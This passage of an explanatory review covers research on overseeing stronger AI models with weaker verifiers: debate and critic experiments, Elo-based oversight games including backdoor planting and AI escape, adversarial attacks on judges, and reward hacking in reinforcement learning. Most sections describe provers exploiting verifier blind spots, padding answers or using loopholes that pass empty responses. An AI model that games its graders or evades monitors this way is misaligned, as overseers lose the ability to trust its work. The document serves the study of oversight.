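The prover's lead over the judge did not determine which pairs benefited from a critic. The critic helped when Qwen3.5-122B, which could solve 74% of the programming problems, was paired with a judge that could solve 65%. It did not help when Qwen3.5-35B, which could solve 65%, was paired with Qwen3-4B, which could solve 52%. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's objections. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judges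 did much less checking of their own when they had a critic's response, and treated its disagreement as one more opinion. Because the study covered only five pairs, they regard this explanation as a hypothesis. Their critics were also free to report what they concluded, and a critic that cooperated with a dishonest prover would remove the benefit.

People also judged more accurately when a second model argued the other side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked participants to choose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. About half the participants began with a mistaken view of the general topic. When two copies of the model argued for opposite statements, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single copy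 argued for one statement, which was as likely to be false as true, accuracy barely changed, going from 51% to 49%.

The single copy is closer to an ordinary prover, and its arguments left people no better at telling true from false. Debate helped, but people were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Carro and colleagues found no comparable gain in most tests with weaker AI models as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance. Both models answered most questions correctly before reading the debates, so their accuracy had less room to rise than the human judges' and more room to fall.

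### Separate ratings for overseer and adversary

Engels and colleagues tried to find a general relation between the capability gap and the chance of successful oversight. They had 14 language models play four games, each between an overseer and an adversary trying to defeat it. Each model played both roles, though a few were left out of one of the games, and received a separate rating for each role, since a model may be better at detecting deception than at deceiving. The Elo formula gives the overseer's chance of winning from the difference between its rating and the adversary's.

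They then asked how these ratings depend on general ability, which they measured by a model's Chatbot Arena score. In their formula, a model that scores below some threshold g₁ is too weak to play properly, and its rating stays at a minimum. Between g₁ and a higher score g₂, the rating rises in a straight line. Above g₂, the rating stays at a maximum because more general ability no longer helps. In noughts and crosses, for example, a perfect player does not improve by becoming more intelligent.

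The slope of the middle part is the number of points a model gains in a particular role for each extra point of general ability, so at a slope of 0, extra general ability doesn't help in that role. Engels and colleagues tested the formula on a counting game with a known perfect strategy, in which players take turns adding one to four and try to reach 21. The ratings showed all three parts, though weaker models fitted the line less well.

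The slopes differed a good deal between the four oversight games. The table also gives the overseer's estimated success when the adversary is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Ratings as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | Overseer's rises, adversary's stays flat | 51.7% |
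| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | Both rise, overseer's faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | Both rise, adversary's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | Overseer's rises, adversary's stays almost flat | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. The Debate slopes also depended on the questions. The table shows results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, more able judges did hardly any better.

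All four success rates come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data, because they are for a 400-point gap and the models in the experiment were at most 274 points apart, with Arena scores from 1103 to 1377. The rates also assume that the overseer can work through intermediate models, using whatever number of stages gives the best result. The estimates would be the same or lower for a single weak overseer facing the adversary directly.

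The flat line for the adversary means that, within the tested range, a stronger adversary was no harder for a fixed verifier to oversee. In Wargames, the overseer's chances depended mainly on its own ability, and it did poorly more because the game was difficult than because of the adversary's lead. The robustness in OpenAI's results could depend on the ratio of verifier to prover or on how well the verifier understands the task. Debate and Wargames fit the second explanation better, at least for provers as similar in strength as these.

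Backdoor Code looks worse, because extra ability helped the adversary more than the overseer. But the adversaries started at a large disadvantage, and even the strongest barely won half their games against the weakest overseers. Stronger adversaries won more often because they more often produced a working fault, but they were no more likely to get a working fault past the overseer. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that honest errors became harder to catch as provers improved. One possible reason for the difference is that the planted faults were simple. Engels and colleagues note that people would often find them obvious.

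In all four games, the adversaries were ordinary models following instructions. Engels and colleagues say that training models to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but they could not do this because many of the models were proprietary. A flat adversary line may therefore mean only that these models did not learn to play the role well from general ability alone. Adversarial training might make the line steeper.

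### Overseeing in stages

If a prover is too far ahead of a verifier to be overseen directly, a chain of intermediate models may help. A trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which, once judged safe, would oversee the next, and so on up to the strongest. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and worked out when it improves the overall chance of success.

Their calculation uses two gaps. The general gap G is the difference in general ability between the strongest adversary and the first overseer. The domain gap D is the difference between their ratings in the particular game. Suppose that both slopes are 1 and that the process has n equal stages. Every stage has to succeed, and the probability that they all do is

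(1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n).

The following figures come from putting round numbers into this formula, with a general gap of 400 points, and not from Engels and colleagues.

| Domain gap | One stage | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 58% | 56% |

The first case is a domain gap of 400. Since the slopes are 1, an overseer and an adversary of equal general ability would also have equal ratings in this game. In a single stage, the adversary is 400 points ahead and the overseer has a 9.1% chance of succeeding. With two stages, each adversary is only 200 points ahead, and each overseer's chance rises to 24%. But both overseers have to succeed, and the chance of that is 24% of 24%, or about 5.8%, which is lower than with a single stage.

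With a domain gap of 0, the game favours the overseer, which would be 400 points ahead of an adversary of equal general ability. A general gap of 400 cancels this advantage, so one stage gives the overseer an even chance. With two stages, each adversary has only 200 extra points of general ability, so each overseer is still 200 points ahead. Each then succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed about 58% of the time. A third stage makes each contest easier again, but it lowers the overall chance of success because all three overseers must succeed.

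Stages can help only if the game favours the overseer at equal ability. If it doesn't, the overseer has less than an even chance at every stage, however small the steps, so each extra stage at least halves the chance that every stage so far has succeeded. Smaller steps can't raise the individual chances enough to compensate. Engels and colleagues prove that one stage is best when the game favours neither side at equal ability, and their numerical results suggest the same for games that favour the adversary.

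The overseer also needs more than a small advantage for two stages to work better than one. With slopes of 1 and a general gap of 400 points, the formula requires a lead of more than about 174 points at equal ability. A 174-point lead means beating an equally able adversary about 73% of the time.

When the slopes differ, the advantage changes along the chain. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the overseer's rating rises faster, so later stages favour the overseer more, and the best number of stages grows with the general gap. In Backdoor Code, the adversary's rating rises faster. Two stages are best for moderate gaps, but for larger gaps the adversary gains the advantage and one stage is best again.

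The formula also assumes that the stages are independent and that a model which has been successfully overseen can be trusted to oversee the next. Engels and colleagues tested neither assumption, since their experiments covered only single contests. The assumption about trust is more doubtful, because catching a model's deception in a game does not make that model honest. An overseer would still need some way to correct the model before relying on its judgment. Closely related models may also share weaknesses, so a false claim that gets past one overseer could get past the next.

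### Does a larger verifier resist attack better?

Besides making arguments, an attacker can fool a model by searching automatically for odd pieces of text that change its verdict. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models of different sizes withstand such searches. Most of the tasks had two possible verdicts, such as whether an email is spam or a film review is positive, so the models were doing much the same job as a verifier. The study used two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, and counted an attack as successful if it reversed a correct verdict.

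Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about a fiftieth of that size. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Even the smallest models were accurate on most of these tasks before the attack, so high accuracy on ordinary inputs was poor evidence of robustness.

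The effect of a capability gap is more regular when the attacker is another language model. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied more than 600 pairs of models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They found that the attacker's success in getting the target to break its safety rules followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the capability gap between the two.

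Size helped more after Howe and colleagues trained the models on successful attacks. Larger models then needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, and were often more robust to kinds of attack they had not trained on. Similarly, larger verifiers in OpenAI's experiment were harder to fool after rounds of training on deceptive solutions. But training a larger model takes more compute per example, so smaller models gained more robustness for the same amount of compute.

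Attack success rose smoothly with the compute used on each attack, against both trained and untrained models. At every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, the attacker also had an advantage, because attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their compute. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and if the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. They illustrate the trend with spam detection, where the largest model had 6.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models now in use.

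## What happens when a model is trained against a verifier weaker than itself?

Training a prover against a verifier is a harder test for the verifier, because the prover can adapt. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, so any kind of wrong answer the verifier accepts becomes more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when the verifier's score rises while real quality falls. OpenAI caused it deliberately in its attacks on small verifiers, but it also happens when developers are only trying to improve a model.

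### How an occasional error becomes a target

Many recent experiments use a training method called GRPO, which reinforces a wrongly accepted answer most strongly when the verifier accepts few other answers to the same problem. GRPO weights each answer by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward of all the answers the prover wrote for that problem, and dividing by their standard deviation. If the verifier accepts only one of eight answers to a hard problem, and that answer is wrong, training reinforces it with a weight of about 2.5. If the verifier had accepted five of the eight, each of the five would have received a weight of only about 0.7.

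Some verifier errors do much less harm than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect verifiers. If a verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, both at random, a correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one earns a. The difference, J = 1 − a − b, measures how much of the learning signal remains. If a and b are both 10%, J is 0.8, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. In one experiment in the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model's score on a maths benchmark still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct.

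A prover can learn to cause a verifier's errors only if they are systematic rather than random. Another experiment in the review used arithmetic problems and a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular word. The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The review concludes that the structure of an error matters more than how often it occurs.

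A fault in the verifier is also more dangerous if the prover can exploit it on many problems. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that hacking increased when the same error earned a reward across more prompts, and that the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. The prover's initial mix of answers matters too. In simulations for *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the prover was already giving some wrong answers that the verifier accepted when training began. Its accuracy fell throughout training, rose before falling, or rose throughout, depending on that mix.

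### The same prover with a weak and a strong verifier

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as facts the answer should mention, and the verifier decided which criteria an answer met. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but its grades were not used in training.

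Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

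HealthBench, a separate test of medical conversations, gave a similar result. The prover trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The prover trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and then stayed roughly steady, ending at 0.316. GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising until about the end of training, so someone monitoring it would have had no reason to stop at step 200.

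The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrank as the model improved. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. A developer could use this signal without a stronger verifier, though it shows only when progress has stopped, not which answers are wrong.

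A better verifier did not correct faults in the rubrics. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and training produced longer answers with more false claims. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier also made answers worse overall, and the decline was more than twice as large.

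"Weak" here describes how well GPT-4o-mini graded answers. The researchers did not show that it was less able than the prover, and OpenAI has not published its size. The researchers ran each setting only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training.

### Which errors do damage?

The panel could make mistakes too, so its scores only approximate the damage. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the damage can be measured exactly. Models had to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked an action, given ten features such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out which features settled each decision. A good explanation cites those features and no others.

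The researchers took a four-billion-parameter model that scored 0.731 on rules held out of training and trained it for 150 steps against verifiers with seven kinds of fault. An exact verifier also scored every attempt, but its scores did not affect the training. The table gives the exact verifier's scores on the held-out rules, with two figures where they ran the training twice.

| Training verifier | Exact score after training |
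|---|---|
| Exact, for comparison | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough to settle the decision, but ignores superfluous ones | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards citing the right features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.692 |
| Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.641 |
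| Uses a rulebook with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a language model, Claude Haiku, to read the explanation | 0.865 |

The prover exploited only the two verifiers that ignored superfluous features. It learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. The first of these verifiers gave the trained model a score of 0.940 on the held-out rules, although the model's exact score had fallen to 0.667.

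The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every answer full marks, which left the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps. Random misreading did more harm than one might expect from the reviewed studies. When the verifier misread 15% of features, the model ended below its starting score. However, each explanation has ten features, so that rate affects about 80% of explanations. The verifier's own score also fell, so a developer would have noticed a problem.

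Training against a verifier with a missing rule, a verifier with coarse categories or the language-model judge did little or no harm. These verifiers often gave the wrong score, but they usually ranked the better of two explanations higher, and the training method depends mainly on ranking. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend testing a verifier's rankings on examples of known quality before training against it.

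The researchers repeated the test of the first over-generous verifier in ten settings with different software, models and training choices. Scores fell in all ten, clearly so in seven, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers could not explain the difference. The prover apparently needed some competence before it could exploit the verifier's fault. In one comparison, Phi-3.5-mini lost almost nothing when its starting score was 0.672, but lost 0.087 to the same verifier after more preparatory training had raised that score to 0.764.

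### Which flaws does a prover find?

A prover can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the answer that sets it off. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems against seven judges with between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters. Each judge compared the prover's answer with a reference answer, but most could be fooled by some kinds of response that contained no solution at all. The researchers studied 14 such patterns and calculated an "exposure" for each:

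exposure = N × p × f,

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of responses in which the prover produces the pattern, and f is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of responses and passes 75% of the time has an exposure of 1.92. The prover can expect about two rewards for it per step. A pattern that always passes but appears once in a thousand responses has an exposure of only 0.26.

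In 12 of the 36 main experiments that Lyu and colleagues ran, the prover exploited a pattern. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs. In other runs, some patterns with low initial exposure spread after a different exploit had taken over.

The researchers gave the prover these habits by adding the 14 patterns to its earlier training data, because the original model had produced one of them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. In three runs without the added data, the prover exploited no flaws within 300 steps. The experiments show that a prover's existing habits affect which flaws it finds, but not that this model would have found them on its own.

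A judge's size and its accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted its safety. The largest judge accepted one of the empty patterns on 85% of problems. The smallest, xVerify, was built specifically to compare answers with a reference. It had about a third as many parameters as the prover, yet it accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and the prover never exploited it. xVerify is a clear case of a small verifier withstanding a larger prover in training, but the reference answer made its task much easier.

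Exposure could rise or fall with a stronger prover. Such a prover may be able to write a long, fluent argument with one hidden gap, which a weaker model never produces, and so reach flaws that previously had almost no exposure. Training with more samples also raises N. Lyu and colleagues looked for 14 patterns and acknowledge that larger models may find others.

However, the prover exploited the judges only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easier problems, correct answers already earned plenty of reward, and an accepted exploit received less than half the weight. A stronger prover will find more problems easy and may have less to gain from cheating on them. The remaining risk would be concentrated on problems near the limit of its ability, which an overseer is least likely to be able to check. Ability isn't the only influence on whether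 a model cheats. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, two Qwen models took up a form of hacking present in their earlier training data, while a Llama model of similar size resisted it.

### Does a stronger prover make the failure worse?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the first direct test, counts against a simple rule that stronger provers do more damage. Gao and colleagues trained language models against a reward model, a learned verifier that gives each answer a score. They used a separate "gold" model's scores to stand in for the true quality of the answers. As training went on, the gold score rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept climbing. This over-optimisation was less severe with larger reward models.

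Gao and colleagues then kept the reward model at 12 million parameters and compared provers with 1.2 billion and 6 billion. The larger prover gained less from training but did not over-optimise more. Both provers' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from their original behaviour, measured by KL divergence. The difference between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same for both. A reward model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

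This is notable because the smaller reward model had only 1/500 as many parameters as the larger prover. But Gao and colleagues compared only two prover sizes, and they warn that the result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be peculiar to their set-up. Because KL divergence measures how far a prover has moved rather than how long it trained, the result also doesn't show that the two provers would fail after the same amount of training.

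Scale AI's researchers later found something similar when they trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini on the medical questions. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but in all three runs the share of criteria newly credited by GPT-4o-mini that the panel rejected started at about 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. More than quadrupling the prover's size made no visible difference to how much it exploited the verifier.

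In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) varied both the prover and the judge. Wang trained provers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths, using judges that had no answer key. For each pair, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training, then kept it fixed. The false acceptance rates before training and near the end of 150 steps were as follows.

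| Judge | 0.5-billion prover | 1.5-billion prover |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | not tested | 55% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% → 86% | 36% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% → 47% | 22% → 54% |

Every judge became much less reliable during training, even the one with about 15 times as many parameters as the prover. Most of the wrong answers that judge accepted were ordinary, fluent solutions. In one, every step was right except the final addition. Larger judges from the same family stayed more reliable, but the larger prover did not consistently reduce reliability more than the smaller one. Its final rate was lower against the 3-billion-parameter judge and higher against the 7-billion-parameter one.

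Wang also compared two pairs to see whether the size gap mattered more than the judge's own ability. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger size advantage over the smaller prover than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one. If the gap mattered more, the 3-billion judge should have taken at least as long to fool. Instead, its prover fooled it to a similar degree 2.6 times sooner. This suggests that the judge's ability mattered more, but Wang tested only 12 pairs and could not formally separate the two explanations. The one judge smaller than its prover, Qwen3-0.6B, did about as badly as a judge the same size as its prover, but both accepted nearly every wrong answer by the end, so any effect of the gap would have been hard to see.

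*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Provers of four sizes learned creative writing from a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, and a separately trained 32-billion-parameter judge measured quality. The 8-billion-parameter prover reached the highest peak in quality but began to decline after about 130 steps. The 4-billion-parameter prover peaked at about step 320, and the two smaller ones at about step 460, near the end of the run. Larger provers may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning, however, larger provers simply wrote better stories. Larger judges also generally produced better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the prover.

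In most of these experiments, the prover was no more capable than the verifier. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a case that matters more for oversight, in which the prover becomes stronger than the verifier. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The prover began slightly below the judge's accuracy of 67% and soon overtook it. Its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the reward it received from the judge kept rising. Training with an answer key instead reached 77% accuracy.

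The prover hacked an even weaker judge faster. Kenton and colleagues describe the problem as worse when the judge is weaker than the prover, but they trained only one prover, so their results can't separate the effect of the gap in ability between the two from the effect of the judge's own ability. Training a critic to argue against each solution kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer.

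A weaker prover can also defeat a stronger verifier, sometimes with tactics it refined against a smaller one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow general instructions. The model exploited a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning. After training against a 4-billion-parameter judge that did reason, it produced misleading answers that earned high scores from the much larger GPT-OSS-120B and from GPT-4.1. The small judge had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, so the two may have shared weaknesses, but GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training.

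### How large were the gaps?

The table compares how much each experiment varied the prover and the verifier. It lists sizes in parameters, whereas OpenAI's size ratios are based on pretraining compute.

| Experiment | Provers | Verifiers | Smallest verifier relative to its prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, comparison of prover sizes | 1.2 and 6 billion | 12 million and 3 billion | 1/500 |
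| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | 7, 14 and 32 billion | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B | unknown |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | about 4 billion | seven kinds of fault | not applicable |
| Lyu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 0.5 to 35 billion | 1/3 |
| Wang | 0.5 and 1.5 billion | 0.6 to 8 billion | 2/5 |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 8 billion | 0.6 to 14 billion | about 1/7 |
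| Kenton and colleagues | one Gemini model | Flash Lite and a weaker judge | undisclosed |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 to 8 billion | 1.7 to 14 billion | 1/2 or less |

All of these experiments varied the verifier, and a more accurate one usually delayed or reduced the damage. Only four clearly set out to compare provers of different sizes. Gao and colleagues and Scale AI found no increase in exploitation with size, Wang's results were mixed, and Raychev and colleagues found that larger provers declined earlier with one kind of judge but not the other. Against any single verifier, the largest prover was at most about thirteen times the size of the smallest.

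Only Gao and colleagues are known to have used a verifier less than a hundredth of the prover's size, and their models were from 2022. Gupta and Joshi found that the provers in the studies they reviewed rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a prover used a Qwen model.

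## Must every fixed verifier have blind spots that a strong optimizer will find?

Few experiments have tested provers much stronger than their verifiers, so the case against small verifiers often rests on a general argument. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) summarise it in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* by saying that a strong enough optimiser will eventually exploit any fixed model of correctness. The full argument has four steps.

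1. A learned verifier is wrong about some inputs, because it learned from a limited number of examples. The false claims it accepts are its blind spots.
2. A prover that can run a copy of the verifier knows every verdict in advance. It can discard the attempts that would fail and submit only one that will pass.
3. If the prover gains from being believed, its search concentrates on the verifier's errors, especially on problems it can't solve honestly.
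4. A stronger prover can search more, so a strong enough one will find a blind spot.

If all four steps hold, a verifier's good record on ordinary mistakes offers no protection against a strong prover.

### The worst-case false acceptance rate

The argument is about the highest false acceptance rate that any prover could achieve. This worst-case rate is

W = sup Pr[the verifier accepts the prover's answer],

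where the supremum, or lowest possible ceiling, covers all provers that submit only wrong answers. The probability covers the choice of problem from a fixed collection and any random choices by the prover or verifier. W can't exceed the soundness error s.

For a verifier that makes no random choices, W is the share of problems on which it accepts at least one wrong answer, no matter how many others it rejects. If every problem has a billion possible wrong answers and the verifier accepts one of them, its false acceptance rate on randomly chosen wrong answers is one in a billion, but W is 100%, because some prover always submits the one it accepts.

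That prover has to find the answer first. If the verifier accepts each independent try with probability q, the chance of at least one acceptance in T tries is 1 − (1 − q)^T. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives this formula for a system that keeps generating answers until one passes. If the verifier accepts one wrong solution in a million, the chance is again about 63% for a million tries, and about 95% for three million. A prover with its own copy of the verifier can make these tries in private, so the overseer sees only the submission that passes.

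Guided search needs far fewer tries than blind search. A wrong solution with 20 yes-or-no choices of wording has 2²⁰ possible versions, or about a million. If the verifier accepts only one of them and the prover learns only whether each version passes, the prover needs about half a million tries on average. But if the verifier gives a score that rises with each right choice, the prover can change one choice at a time, keep the changes that help, and find the accepted version after scoring at most 21.

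Real scores are less orderly, but they can still guide a search. Reddy and Karmakar tested this on short programs made from six arithmetic instructions. Their learned verifier estimated a program's quality from the instructions it contained, without running it. At each step, an attacker tried 16 small changes and kept the version with the highest score. Within about 15 steps, or 240 candidates out of roughly 46,000 possible programs, the attacker had pushed the verifier's score as high as it would go. The resulting programs gave the right output only 18% of the time. The same search reached 87% when the score came from running the programs.

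The attack was less effective against language models judging real code. Reddy and Karmakar let an attacker model revise its code four times and showed it the judge's score after each revision, but the average score fell from 0.68 to 0.57. Four revisions are very little search, so the attack's failure is only weak evidence that the judge is robust.

### Does an error have to exist?

The first step is false for some verifiers. A verifier that checks a factorisation by multiplying the factors has no blind spots if its arithmetic is correct, and some randomised checks keep W low against every prover. A verifier that rejects everything also has no blind spots, so the argument must also assume that the verifier accepts a useful share of correct work.

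Yampolskiy (2016) argues in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that any verifier, whether a person or a program, may make a mistake, so it needs another verifier to check it, and that one needs another, without end. More checking raises confidence but never makes it complete. This is a good reason not to call any verifier certain, but it doesn't show that a particular verifier has an error or that a prover could exploit one. For example, if a computer's memory fails at random, a prover can't design a proof to take advantage of the failure.

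It is hard to dispute that learned verifiers have blind spots in practice. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) put the number of possible texts in their experiments at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰. A verifier that misjudged only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of these texts would still be wrong about at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them.

Some errors turn up without much searching. In another test, Reddy and Karmakar had Claude Haiku 4.5 write at least 32 programs for each of a set of coding problems and used the same model as a judge to score them without running them. They did not tell the model to deceive the judge. On 13% of the problems that allowed a comparison, the judge gave 0.8 or more to at least one program that scored 0.2 or less when the researchers ran the tests.

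There is also a theoretical result for verifiers weaker than the system they check. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that there are language models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### When is an error too costly to find?

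A verifier can have errors that even a strong optimizer never finds. Every password system accepts some string of characters, but a guesser who learns only that each attempt was wrong may never find it. A verifier's errors would be similarly hard to find if they were few and scattered, and the optimizer had no scores to guide its search.

The number of wrong answers a prover must draw at random before one is accepted depends on how the verifier's scores for wrong answers are distributed. If the scores follow a bell curve and the verifier accepts only answers that score more than five standard deviations above the average wrong answer, the prover will need about 3.5 million draws. With the threshold at six standard deviations, it will need about a billion.

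Wrong answers may also get high scores much more often than a bell curve predicts. If the share of wrong answers scoring above x falls only as 1/x², raising the threshold from five to six increases the number of tries needed by just 44%. A strict threshold therefore protects well against random search if scores follow a bell curve, but poorly if high scores are this common. In both cases, it also makes the verifier reject more correct answers.

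An overseer can't tell which case applies from the verifier's average false acceptance rate on ordinary mistakes. The overseer would have to know how the verifier scores very unusual answers, which ordinary tests rarely include. A prover that keeps adjusting its answers to raise their scores may also reach a high-scoring wrong answer long before a random search would.

The prover's access to the verifier also matters. A prover without a copy of the verifier can't be sure which answers it will accept, though the prover may learn from earlier decisions or practise on a similar model. If the verifier makes random choices after receiving the answer, even a prover with an exact copy can learn only the probability of acceptance. The second step of the argument is therefore strongest for a deterministic verifier that the prover can consult as often as it likes. A judge that supplies the reward in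 training comes close to this case, since the prover gets a score for every answer it writes.

### Does picking the top-scoring answer ruin the results?

Even a prover trying to help can select for the verifier's errors. In best-of-N selection, a prover writes N answers and submits the one the verifier scores highest. The verifier has probably overrated that answer, though it may still be a good one.

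A simple model shows why. Let each answer have a quality Q, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The verifier sees only the score Q + E, where the error E also follows a bell curve, has mean 0 and variance 3, and is independent of Q. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.5. Reddy and Karmakar prove that, when score and quality follow a joint bell curve like this,

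expected quality of the winner = correlation × expected quality of the best answer.

With 4,096 answers, the best one is about 3.6 standard deviations above average. The verifier's choice is about 1.8 above average, which is half the ideal gain. A simulation by Reddy and Karmakar gave 50.2%. The chosen answer's score in this example is about 7.2, of which 5.4 is error, so three-quarters of its apparent lead is false. The search has concentrated on errors, as the third step predicts, but the chosen answer is still far better than a typical one.

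The outcome changes if very large errors are more common. Suppose quality follows the same bell curve, but the share of answers with an error above x is 1/x² for any x of at least 1. Among ten answers, the largest error will typically be about 3, so differences in quality can still affect the choice. Among 10,000 answers, it will typically be about 100, while nearly all the qualities lie between −4 and 4. The answer with the largest error will then almost always be chosen, and its quality will be close to average, so searching through more answers erases the gain.

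Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results, assuming that error is independent of quality. They call an error heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, demanding ever higher scores eventually selects answers of only average quality. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected answers keeps rising as the required score rises.

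They find a similar problem in training, where developers often penalise a prover's KL divergence from its original behaviour. If the verifier's errors are heavy-tailed, a prover can still get an arbitrarily high average reward while barely diverging. It can do this by behaving as before almost all the time and very occasionally giving an answer that the verifier hugely overrates, so its answers need not improve on average.

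Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed reward distributions. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text also found none with an enormous reward. This is mildly reassuring, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and both models are small by current standards.

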